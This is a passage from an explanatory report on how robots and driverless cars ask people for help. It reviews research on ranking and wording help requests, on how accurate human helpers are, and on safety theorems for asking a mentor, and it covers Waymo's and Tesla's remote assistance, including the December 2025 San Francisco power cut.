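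Early in training, however, helpers who follow this ranking leave stuck robots where they are. The policy is still so poor that freed robots would soon get stuck again, and helpers teach the fleet more by steering the robots that are still moving. This makes sense for training but would not suit a delivery service.

Hoque and colleagues compared this ranking with four others on 100 simulated robots, and also tested it on four real arms with two remote helpers. They report a return on human effort up to 8.8 times as high as with the other rankings. This measure rewards using little human time, so it doesn't show how many errors a good ranking prevents.

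For robots already in use, it may be better to rank requests by how much harm waiting does. Suppose one robot has a 15-second question and loses $1 for every minute it waits, while another needs a six-minute takeover and loses $2 per minute. Answering the question first costs 50 cents in waiting, while starting with the takeover costs $6. If losses grow steadily, the person helping can minimize the total by dividing each robot's loss per minute by the minutes of help it needs and serving the highest result first. The rule doesn't work for a drone that loses nothing by hovering until it suddenly has to fly home, so requests with deadlines need separate treatment.

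A busy operator who makes the robots ask less often can undo a statistical guarantee. With risk control, engineers have already chosen the passing threshold with the fewest requests, so any threshold that produces fewer has either failed the test or never been tested. If helpers are overloaded, it is safer to give the robots less work, for example by pausing the tasks that generate the most requests.

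### Whether robots need less help as they learn

Operators would need fewer helpers if robots learned from each answer. The robot in R2-VLA, for example, succeeded more often and asked less over its rounds of adaptation. Most of the recent evidence from real robots comes from training methods in which a person watches and takes over whenever they choose. In one widely used method, HIL-SERL, a robot practises a task and learns from a reward for success, while a person corrects it when it goes wrong.

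Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, try to automate most of these corrections. Their software estimates how close the robot is to finishing, as a value V between 0 and 1, and looks for a lack of progress over several steps. Leaving out a factor that gives older steps less weight, it computes

risk = (1 − V) × sum over recent steps of (expected progress − actual progress)

Suppose V is 0.4, the expected progress is 0.02 per step, and V has changed by 0.02, 0 and −0.01 in the last three steps. The shortfalls are 0, 0.02 and 0.03, so the risk is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. A single bad step raises the risk only slightly, which is useful because V often dips briefly while a robot adjusts its grip. If the risk is too high, the software searches its memory for a similar failure and steers the robot towards a state from which that earlier attempt made good progress.

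The team trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The arm succeeded in 88% of trials on average, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL. That difference is seven extra successes in 100 trials, which could be due to chance. The share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%, a much larger change that occurred in all five tasks.

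*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026), a successor to the earlier study, compared both methods with its own on five tasks. Three of the tasks also appeared in the earlier study, so these results can be checked.

| Method | Success, first study | Human control, first study | Success, second study | Human control, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
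| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | not tested | not tested | 89.7% | 0.8% |

In the second study, UniIntervene no longer succeeds more often than HIL-SERL, but it still needs far less human control. The two studies may not be fully independent, since UniIntervene's human-control rates for inserting a tube and wiping a whiteboard are identical in both. HIL-SERL's rates differ a lot between the studies. For wiping a whiteboard, a person controlled 31% of steps in the first study and 63% in the second, with the same model of robot arm. If a person decides when to step in, the rate may depend as much on that person's habits as on the robot.

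UniIntervene++ reduces human control to less than 1% by giving the robot two automated helpers. One steers the arm back towards a recorded successful movement. The other is a program for the task that combines ready-made movements, such as opening the gripper and trying a grasp again. A scheduler learns which helper should take over and when, and is penalized slightly each time it uses one. It must also periodically leave the robot's own policy in control for a while, because if the policy always gets help, there is no way to tell when it no longer needs any.

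In total, the robot received help during 56% of training steps, nearly all of it from software. That total is about the same as the 54% with HIL-SERL. When Lin and colleagues removed the program that provided this help, success fell to zero on both of the tasks they checked. The figure for human control excludes any work needed to prepare such a program for each task.

The robot did need less help as it trained, at least on the task of moving a ring from one place to another. Its success rate rose from zero to 88%, and the share of time its own policy was in control rose from 36% to 91%. Replacing the learned scheduler with random choices among the same controllers reduced the final success rate from 88% to 75% on this task and from 85% to 80% on towel folding. The timing and type of help seem to matter, although the random version didn't necessarily give the same amount of help.

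Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, found a similar decline with human help alone. Their system, HiRe-MoMa, keeps a wheeled two-armed robot's original policy unchanged and trains a second network to correct the robot's movements. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset took over when failure was imminent but still avoidable. The share of steps under human control fell from about 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. After 25 to 40 minutes of practice per task, success rose from 50% to 95% for placing bread on a plate and from 45% to 90% for sweeping up litter.

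On a longer task, in which the robot first had to fetch the bread from another table, the score rose only from 22.5% to 40%, even though human control declined there too. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to hardware problems that small corrections can't overcome, such as sticking wheels and the arm's limited reach. A falling help rate can therefore mean either that the robot has learned the task or that the available help no longer makes a difference.

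### Help in training and help in use

Low rates of human control during training are weak evidence of how many people a working fleet needs. HiRe-MoMa's operator controlled the robot for 0–3% of the steps near the end of training, but supervised every run from start to finish. Gong and colleagues say the trained robots are not yet reliable enough to work unsupervised around people.

Help during training and help during use also take different amounts of a person's time. Training takes up that time once, and a whole fleet can use the resulting policy. A half-hour run with 15% human control involves less than five minutes of steering and half an hour of watching. Help during use is needed for as long as the robots work. If each of 100 robots needs human control for just 1% of the time, the fleet keeps one person busy the whole time it runs, not counting waiting or surges in demand.

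The two kinds of help overlap when a fleet keeps learning on the job, as Hoque and colleagues envisage. Each answer may then prevent similar requests from every robot in the fleet. But robots in training studies repeat the same few tasks, whereas a working fleet keeps meeting new objects, places and instructions. The number of helpers a fleet needs in the long run depends on whether it learns faster than new situations appear.

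### A theorem about asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, under certain assumptions, a machine can ask for help less and less often and still be almost as safe as the person it asks. Most learning theory assumes that a machine can try everything and make up for its mistakes later. They instead study settings where a single mistake may be a catastrophe, which they define as any harm that can't be repaired, such as crashing a robotic vehicle.

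At each of T steps, the machine either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Let μ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at a given step, provided none has happened before. The chance of avoiding it throughout is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Even if every μ is 99.9%, the product over 1,000 steps is only 37%. The theorem is about regret, the gap between the mentor's product and the machine's, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. The share of steps at which the machine asks for help also shrinks towards zero.

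The proof relies on three main assumptions:

- *Similar situations call for similar actions.* If the mentor's action was right in one situation, using it in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them, where L is a fixed number.
- *The mentor's behaviour is learnable.* It belongs to a known family of policies, simple enough for an ordinary learning program to pick up if mistakes were harmless.
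- *The mentor is safe.* The theorem only promises that the machine will be nearly as safe as the mentor, so an unreliable mentor makes the promise worthless.

The method combines random checks with a test for unfamiliar situations. The machine keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. At randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently. At other steps, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose the action that candidate would take. If that situation is too different from the current one, the machine asks the mentor; otherwise, it takes the action.

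The random checks limit how many mistakes the machine makes, and the familiarity test limits the damage from each. If L is 0.1 and the machine only acts within a distance of 0.01 from a known case, a mistake adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. Requests become rarer because each answer also covers similar situations, so over a long working life most new situations resemble an old one. Engineers have to know the length of that life in advance, because they can make the random checks rarer and the familiarity test stricter when it is longer.

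The guaranteed decline can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe a situation, the guaranteed share of steps with a request shrinks roughly in proportion to

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

To halve the formula's limit on how often it asks for help, a robot must work 64 times as long if n = 1 and about 4 trillion times as long if n = 10. A robot's camera images contain thousands of numbers, which would make n far larger, although a much shorter description might be enough. The limit is for the worst case and real robots could do far better, but it gives an operator no basis for planning to cut staff.

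### When requests cannot become rare

Plaut and colleagues also prove that the first assumption is not enough without the second. They imagine a line of possible situations divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, with no pattern from one section to the next. The mentor always knows which action is safe, but a machine that rarely asks has to guess in most sections.

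Suppose L is 1 and the machine makes a million decisions across 10,000 sections. Each wrong guess adds a risk of at most 0.005%, and 0.0025% on average. If the machine has asked about almost none of the sections, it guesses wrong half the time, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about four in a million. A robot in such a world would need constant supervision, because any machine that asks at a shrinking share of steps faces almost certain catastrophe as T grows, even though the mentor is never at risk.

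The first assumption is necessary too, because if a tiny difference between two situations can be fatal, the machine must never make a mistake. This is a serious problem for robots, because objects made of different materials, such as a metal bowl and a silver-painted plastic one, can look almost identical to a camera. The assumption could still hold if the robot's software described situations by what matters, such as the bowl's material, but engineers would have to find such a description or train a network to produce one.

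The 2024 result covers only safety. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to machines that must also earn rewards and whose actions change what happens next. The paper illustrates the difficulty with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, a machine cannot tell which to choose, and it cannot undo its choice. If the machine can ask a mentor, then under assumptions similar to those of the 2024 result, its average reward per step approaches the mentor's and its requests again become rare.

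Plaut and colleagues start the machine and the mentor in the same place and compare everything that follows, so a robot that drives off a cliff loses all the reward it could still have earned. This comparison is stricter than a common alternative, which measures only how well a machine acts in the situations it gets itself into. By that standard, the wrecked robot does as well as possible after the fall, because no action makes any difference.

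In both papers, the mentor is always available, answers before the machine has to act and causes no harm by stepping in. The theorems therefore assume there are always enough helpers. They also limit how many requests a robot makes over its working life, but not when it makes them. Robots in a fleet can share what they learn, but a new package design or a change in the road layout may affect all of them on the same day. An operator who had cut staff because requests had become rare could then have too few people to answer them.

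## Whether the person gives the right help

Help that arrives in time can still be wrong. Many deferral methods assume the helper is reliable, and many experiments use software in place of a person. In studies with real people, helpers often misunderstand what the robot needs, and even experienced helpers often make clumsy corrections.

### Choosing words the listener will understand

A robot that only says "Help me" leaves the person to work out what is wrong. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) describe a team of robots that assemble IKEA tables and ask a person for specific help. Before and after each step, the software compares the positions of the parts with what the plan requires. If a robot should be holding a table leg but isn't, the software works out what a person could do to fix the problem, then searches for a sentence that describes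 that action. The researchers call this inverse semantics because the software takes a model for understanding language and uses it in reverse, going from an action to words.

The software builds candidate sentences from a small grammar and scores them. A simple score measures how well a sentence fits the desired action in the present scene. Every added phrase multiplies this score by a number no higher than 1, so short sentences win even when they are ambiguous. A better score also models the listener:

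score = fit with the desired action / total fit with every action the listener might choose

Suppose one white leg lies on a black table and another on the floor, and the robot needs the one on the table. "Give me the white leg" fits each leg at 0.9, so it scores 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5. Adding "that is on the black table" lowers the fit to 0.81 for the leg on the table and 0.09 for the one on the floor. The score rises to 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.9, so the robot uses the longer sentence.

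In an online test, people saw a picture of a scene with a request and picked the matching action from five videos, so random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Request | Right video chosen |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Fixed template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Sentence that best fits the scene | 52% |
| Sentence chosen with a model of the listener | 64% |
| Sentence written by a person | 94% |

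Modelling the listener clearly helped, but the high score for handwritten requests shows that the wording could have been much better. Many people confused the leg "near" the black table with the one "under" it.

Sixteen people then worked beside the real robots for 15 minutes each while doing their own assembly task. Half heard only "Please help me", and half heard requests chosen with the listener model. The share of interventions without a mistake was 57% in the first group and 78% in the second. The share that solved the problem within a minute was 70% in the first group and 80% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. People could try several things within the minute, so a vague request often led to a few wrong attempts but not to failure. If the robot needed help with a glass jar instead of a table leg, the first wrong attempt might break the jar.

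The experimenters also had to step in 39 times to prevent damage to the robots or deal with software faults. Untrained helpers therefore couldn't give the robots all the help they needed, however well the robots phrased their requests.

### The same request, different listeners

The listener model in inverse semantics describes a single typical person. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, tested how much listeners differ by giving the same request to people with different information. They built a browser game in which one player sees the robot's problem and writes a single request on its behalf. Other players read the request and try to solve the problem within three or four minutes, without asking questions. "Experts" see extra information on their screens, such as the names of the robot's parts, while "novices" don't. The labels don't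 reflect experience with robots.

The game has four tasks: driving a robot to a hidden goal, connecting two of its parts, fetching an object from another room, and finding a robot in a building before repairing it. Of the 240 participants, 62 wrote requests and the rest received them, 53 playing as experts and 125 as novices. On the 321 requests that both experts and novices received, experts succeeded 77% of the time and novices 60%. The gap remained in several statistical checks, but it fell just short of statistical significance in a comparison of each recipient's overall success rate.

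The gap was widest when players had to connect two parts with invented names such as "Vornak" and "Torvin".

| How the request described the parts | Experts who succeeded | Novices who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| By name only | 89% | 7% |
| By name and appearance | 94% | 58% |
| By appearance only | 86% | 69% |

Ekpo and colleagues didn't assign these wordings at random, so people who described the parts' appearance may also have written better requests in other ways. The pattern still makes sense, because searching doesn't reveal which part is the Vornak. When players had to fetch an object, novices could learn the names of rooms by walking into them, and the difference between experts and novices was small and could be due to chance. A robot that can include only one detail in its request should therefore choose one that the person can't easily find out alone.

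The writers knew what information their readers might lack, but many still left it out. Language models had a similar problem. When GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the requests, experts succeeded in 74% of trials and novices in 57.5%. Novices did better with these requests than with human-written ones in all four tasks, but Ekpo and colleagues collected the two sets of results separately, so the players may have differed.

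They also adapted the two scores from inverse semantics to pick one human-written request for each of eight scenes. With the score based only on the scene, experts succeeded 87.5% of the time and novices 25%. With the score that used a general model of listeners, both groups succeeded 62.5% of the time. Eight scenes are very few, but the result suggests that wording requests for an average listener can help novices while making experts less successful. A robot that knows whether it is talking to a technician or a visitor could word its request for that person.

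A real helper can usually ask what the robot means, which would probably narrow these gaps. But 65% of the participants who named their field worked in or studied computing, engineering or robotics, so the general public might do worse. Players could also fail by running out of time, which may be less harmful on a real robot than connecting the wrong parts.

### What people do when they take over

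Taking control of a robot avoids the problem of wording but requires more skill. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all experienced in controlling robots remotely, as they supervised a simulated arm learning three tasks. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The team separately trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate, at every step, how far the arm was from finishing.

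People usually took over after the arm had stopped making progress or started to move away from its goal. The quality of its latest action was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. A rule based on recent progress only partly predicted their decisions. It flagged 61% of the steps at which people intervened, but people intervened at only 17.5% of the steps it flagged. Waiting for progress to stall is reasonable when a gripper has missed a block, since little gets worse in the meantime, but it is a poor way to protect a glass that is already slipping.

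The corrections were often inefficient. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the estimated number of steps to the goal after a person's action by the number after the best available action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations of the whole task. People may find it harder to rescue a robot from an awkward position than to do the task from the start.

The team also measured progress over each whole intervention:

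progress = reduction in steps left to the goal / steps taken

An expert whose every step shortens the remaining path by one step scores 1. A 20-step correction that reduces the distance from 60 steps to 50 scores 0.5. The score was below 1 in 83% of interventions. In 30% it was negative, which means the arm ended up further from its goal than before the person took over.

How the person's action compares with the robot's own choice matters more for deciding whether to hand over control. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better in 52% to 70% of corrections. This measure may be too harsh, because it comes from a trained policy that may score one way of doing the task higher than another that also works, such as approaching an object from the right rather than the left. Participants also had to steer with a 3D mouse and two camera views, which is harder than reaching in by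 hand. But they were experienced operators with nothing else to do, so the results are a strong reason not to assume that people's corrections are right.

They are also a problem for robots that learn by copying corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, treats a correction mainly as a hint about what to try. The robot learns from success at the task, with a small bonus for actions like the person's, and copies the corrections only weakly. The software keeps a separate estimate of success that excludes the bonus. Otherwise, the bonus would spread back to the actions before the takeover and reward the robot for the mistakes that made a person step in.

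On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials, while a method that combined copying with learning from success never did. In a coffee-pouring task, the figures were 70% and 30%, though with only ten trials each. Q-OIL also needed less human control during training in both tasks. In simulations with a perfect helper, most of the methods tested did well, and Q-OIL's advantage grew as the helper got worse. A method that does well with a perfect simulated helper may therefore perform poorly with a real person.

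### Needless requests and inattentive helpers

A helper who answers the first few requests carefully may become less careful over time. When a robot rarely fails, most of its requests may be false alarms. Someone who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 requests has a reason to check the next one less closely. They may also trust the robot more than its record justifies, which researchers call overtrust.

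In the example of 1,000 decisions, suppose each of the robot's 200 requests displays its best guess, and the person approves half of the guesses without looking. The robot is wrong in 35% of the cases it asks about, so these 100 approvals let through 35 errors. The person makes 2 more errors in the cases they check, and the robot makes 30 in the decisions it keeps, so the total error rate is 6.7% instead of 3.4%. If the person approves every guess without looking, the error rate is 10%, the same as if the robot had never asked.

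Asking more often can then raise the total error rate. With the same signal, a robot that makes 400 requests instead of 200 would catch about 88 of its 100 errors instead of 70. With a careful helper, the total error rate would fall to 2.0%. But if the extra false alarms lead the person to approve a quarter of the requests unread, 22 of those 88 errors go uncorrected and the total is 4.0%, which is higher than with 200 requests and a careful helper. The two totals are equal when the person approves about 18% of the 400 requests unread. An engineer could measure this share by occasionally inserting a request with a guess known to be wrong.

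A person who hasn't been following the robot also needs time to understand the situation, as drivers do after looking away from the road. Having the person watch constantly doesn't reliably solve this, because it is hard to stay attentive to a robot that rarely fails.

Short experiments can't show how helpers change over months of use. Participants in Tellex and colleagues' study worked with the robots for 15 minutes, and the median listener session in Ekpo and colleagues' game lasted 11 minutes. Helpers could take much longer to become careless about what they approve, so short trials probably make them look more reliable than they would be in daily work.

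### Whether people are willing to help

Robots without a dedicated helper depend on whoever is nearby. *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* describes an office experiment by Rosenthal and colleagues in which the occupants were willing to help with all three tasks the robot needed help with, however large the request. But willing people can be out of the room or too busy, and office workers who see the same robot every day may be more helpful than strangers.

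*Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) describes 216 requests for help from a robot in city situations, such as being stuck or having its way blocked. Each participant received nine requests, in three styles labelled "Work", "Care" and "Play". People helped in most cases. They were most willing when the robot was playful and least willing in the "Work" style, in which two participants refused to free a stuck robot because pushing it took too much effort. When the robot got no help in the other two styles, it was because people hadn't fully understood what it wanted. Requests in these styles may therefore attract more helpers but leave some of them unsure what to do. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, so people hurrying to work might help less often.

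*Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) reports that people help more when a robot states its limitations, but not when it states its intentions. Saying "I can't climb this kerb" may therefore work better than saying "I am delivering a parcel", and the statement about the kerb also gives the person a clue about what to do.

In *Helping Robots in the Presence of Bystanders*, Papenmeier, Korbanka and colleagues describe the bystander effect as people being less willing to help another person when others are present. If the effect extends to robots, a robot should address one person rather than call out to everyone, because each person in a crowd may wait for someone else to act.

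People's willingness to help and their sense of having helped are poor substitutes for measuring the result. In the user study of *VADER* (2024), a system that lets table-wiping robots ask people for help, participants agreed more strongly that they had helped successfully when the robot asked than when it didn't. This difference is expected because the other version never asked for anything, and it doesn't show that their help was right.

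### Options, context and second opinions

Giving the person a few options can make answers faster and clearer. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) points out that choosing between candidate actions settles what the robot should do, whereas a yes or no may only lead to another question. If the robot asks "Should I take the metal bowl?" and the person says no, the robot still has to find out whether to take the plastic bowl or stop. But a list can encourage people to pick the first item without thinking. Shuffling the options would make this easier to detect, although KnowNo's guarantee for tasks with several acceptable steps relies on showing the options in order of score.

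A request can also include context. The survey gives the example "I cannot find X, but I can see Y", which tells the person what is missing and what is available. A robot could add its best guess, how uncertain it is, and what its sensors detect. A best guess saves time when it is right, but an inattentive helper may approve a wrong one. A camera image is probably safer, because the person can check it against the question.

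If a person's answer seems doubtful, asking them again is unlikely to help. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) makes this point by comparing people with sensors. A robot can average out a sensor's random noise by taking several readings, but a person who has misread the situation will usually repeat the same answer.

A second person may catch the first person's mistake. Suppose two people each err in 20% of cases, independently. Both are wrong in only 4% of cases, so a robot that acts only when they agree will act wrongly in at most 4%. But they disagree in at least 32% of cases, and the robot then has to stop or find a third person. Every request also takes up two helpers, which could overload a busy team. If both people misunderstand the same ambiguous sentence, their errors aren't independent and the second opinion adds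 little. The robot should then change the wording or add a picture before it asks someone else.

A robot can also learn whom to ask. Rosenthal and colleagues model each person in an office building by their location, the chance that they respond (availability), the chance that a response is correct (accuracy) and the cost of interrupting them. The chance of getting a correct answer is

availability × accuracy

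Suppose Ana responds to 90% of requests and 60% of her answers are right, while Ben responds to 60% and 95% of his answers are right. The robot gets a correct answer in 54% of attempts with Ana and 57% with Ben, but it gets a wrong answer in 36% of attempts with Ana and only 3% with Ben. When Ben doesn't respond, the robot can tell that it still needs help. If it can wait safely, it should go to Ben, even if his office is further away.

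The software has to estimate these figures from experience. Rosenthal and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. With two simulated helpers who responded 70% and 40% of the time, it estimated 67% and 41% after 5,000 runs. At ten runs a day, that would take more than a year, by which time people may have changed offices. When a robot asks where it is and nobody answers, it also can't be sure whose office it is outside, so it may count the silence against the wrong person.

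### How many mistakes the person can make

In the example of 1,000 decisions, the robot would be wrong in 35% of the cases it sends to the person, so asking reduces errors only if the person is wrong in fewer than 35% of them. With the two weaker signals considered earlier, the cases sent include fewer of the robot's errors, and this limit falls to 27% or 17.5%.

The table shows the total error rate for each of three helpers. The two less accurate helpers are wrong in 23% and 40% of cases, roughly the failure rates of experts and novices on the same requests in Ekpo and colleagues' game. That game was very different from this example, so the figures only illustrate how much the helper's accuracy matters.

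| Robot's own error rate on the cases it asks about | Helper wrong in 2% | Helper wrong in 23% | Helper wrong in 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.4% | 7.6% | 11.0% |
| 27% | 5.0% | 9.2% | 12.6% |
| 17.5% | 6.9% | 11.1% | 14.5% |

Without help, the robot is wrong in 10% of decisions. The least accurate helper increases that error rate with every signal, and the middle helper increases it with the weakest signal. A robot used for new tasks, where signals are least reliable, therefore needs the most accurate helpers.

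The limit is much looser when the robot can't do the step at all. When CoBot needs a door opened, even a helper who often fails is better than none. The same is true of an assembly robot that can't reach a table leg, as long as a wrong attempt does no damage.

The limit is tighter when a person's mistakes do more harm than the robot's. If a person's wrong answer does twice as much harm on average as a robot's error, the break-even rate in the first row falls from 35% to 17.5%. A person's mistakes could do more harm if the robot moves slowly when it is unsure but at full speed once a person has confirmed the action. An average error rate is a poor guide to mistakes like a remote helper's wrong answer to a driverless taxi about a school bus. For such cases, an engineer can limit what a person's answer authorises, for example by keeping the robot's speed low and its collision checks active after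 the reply.

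## Driverless cars and their remote helpers

Driverless taxis test all five premises at once, on public roads and with helpers who may be thousands of kilometres away. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how their remote helpers work. Their replies are the most detailed public account of remote help for driverless cars, although the companies were answering a critic and withheld many of the figures he asked for.

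Aurora's driverless trucks use a basic form of remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that a truck can request help with problems such as an unusual road closure, and a specialist replies with information or advice. The truck acts on the advice only if its software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, the truck is supposed to get to safety, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

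### How a Waymo asks for help

Waymo's arrangement is also robot-gated. Its helpers, whom the company calls remote assistance agents, don't watch the cars and wait for trouble. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if its software could confidently proceed without any. The request then goes through four steps:

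1. Waymo's system passes it to a free agent who has qualified to handle that kind of question.
2. The agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras and replies with a fact, some advice or a suggested path.
3. The car's software checks the reply against current sensor data, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
4. The agent returns to a shared pool and may help a different car next.

The simplest requests are about whether someone is still in the car or whether it needs cleaning. In harder cases, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. In one example from Waymo, the car waits to follow a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride across it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, the agent suggests rejoining the road, and the car drives on.

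The car drives itself throughout, and its software remains responsible for avoiding collisions. An agent couldn't prevent them, because a reply takes seconds to arrive. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, so many requests are early precautions. Asking early gives the agent more time but lengthens the queue when many cars request help.

A separate US team of senior agents handles emergencies such as collisions, talks to the police and passengers, and arranges towing. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) hit a child in Santa Monica, and the child reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the car braked and stopped in its lane. Remote agents had no part in the braking, but one in Michigan then called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

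### Tesla's last resort

Tesla has run a driverless taxi service in Austin since June 2025. Its helpers also answer requests from a queue, but they have more power over the car. They can give it advice, change its path, nudge it forwards or backwards, unlock its doors or restart its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it directly. Tesla told Markey in its letter that this is rare, must begin from a standstill and is limited to 10 mph (16 km/h).

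This lets a helper quickly move a car that is blocking the road, without waiting for someone to reach it. However, the helper now has to steer safely using slightly old images. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. The low speed limits the damage a mistake can do, but a helper could still drive into a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving on the road. It does have a tool that lets a senior agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Waymo's approach avoids most of the danger of remote driving, but a car whose software can't find a way forward may have to wait for someone to come and move it.

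### Where the helpers are and how long they take

The table combines the companies' letters with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation. Each delay is the time information takes to travel one way between car and helper.

| Company | Where helpers work | Can they move the vehicle directly? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Only with the 2 mph tool | Median of 150 ms in the US and 250 ms abroad |
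| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | Texas and Pittsburgh | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a local driving licence and a clean record, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Tesla's helpers must have held a US licence for at least three years. Markey's office considers Waymo's policy an unprecedented risk, because a foreign licence doesn't show that someone knows American traffic law. The concern is reasonable, but a licence from any country is weak evidence that someone can interpret an unfamiliar junction through a camera.

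The office also criticises the delays. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.1 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.5 metres in 250. That difference would matter to someone steering the car, but it matters much less for a question that takes seconds to answer, particularly if the car is already stopped.

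Waiting for a free agent could take far longer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

### How often the cars ask

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles get help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, while May Mobility argued that its numbers would be misleading without a standard measure. May Mobility's argument has some merit, since some companies may count requests that the car resolves by itself and others may not. But companies could publish totals with and without those requests, along with the share of answers that changed what the car did.

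Waymo says only that its requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved. Its staffing figures give a rough upper limit on the request rate. The fleet drove about four million miles a week in February 2026, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. If every agent had spent every minute answering 30-second requests, each would have answered 120 an hour, or one every 2.8 miles driven. If agents were busy only a tenth of the time, the rate would be one every 28 miles. The number of staff therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars need help often or rarely.

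Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors that has since closed its service, was more open. In November 2023, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time on average in complex city traffic. The company also said a car started a remote-assistance session every four to five miles. As with Waymo, some of those sessions ended without a person doing anything. The figures are too old to describe today's driverless cars.

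### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution when its service was small. The check had worked in smaller outages, but this time too many cars needed confirmation at once.

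Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some lights went dark as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and agents took longer to answer. Some cars remained stopped at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots.

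Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. The company recorded 1,593 stops there, about two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a car that can't proceed without outside help. Several reports of 1,500 or more stalled robotaxis appear to be based on the number of stops rather than the number of cars. Waymo notes that ordinary traffic jams caused some of the stops. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. The company also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

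The city's experience was worse than these figures suggest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The backlog therefore affected both the cars and the people trying to clear the road.

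Cars that waited at the junctions were therefore not safely stopped. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis also blocked one another. A remote agent who helps one car at a time may then have to free a particular car first, and software that treats each car separately wouldn't show which one.

The episode is hard to reconcile with the assurance in Waymo's letter that its cars keep making their own decisions while they wait for an answer. That may be true of most requests, but the company told the commission that its cars wait at a dark traffic light until an agent has dealt with the request, so a car that got no answer kept waiting.

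### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that it can respond sooner. It can also mark an area as having a power cut. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain says that cars notified of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

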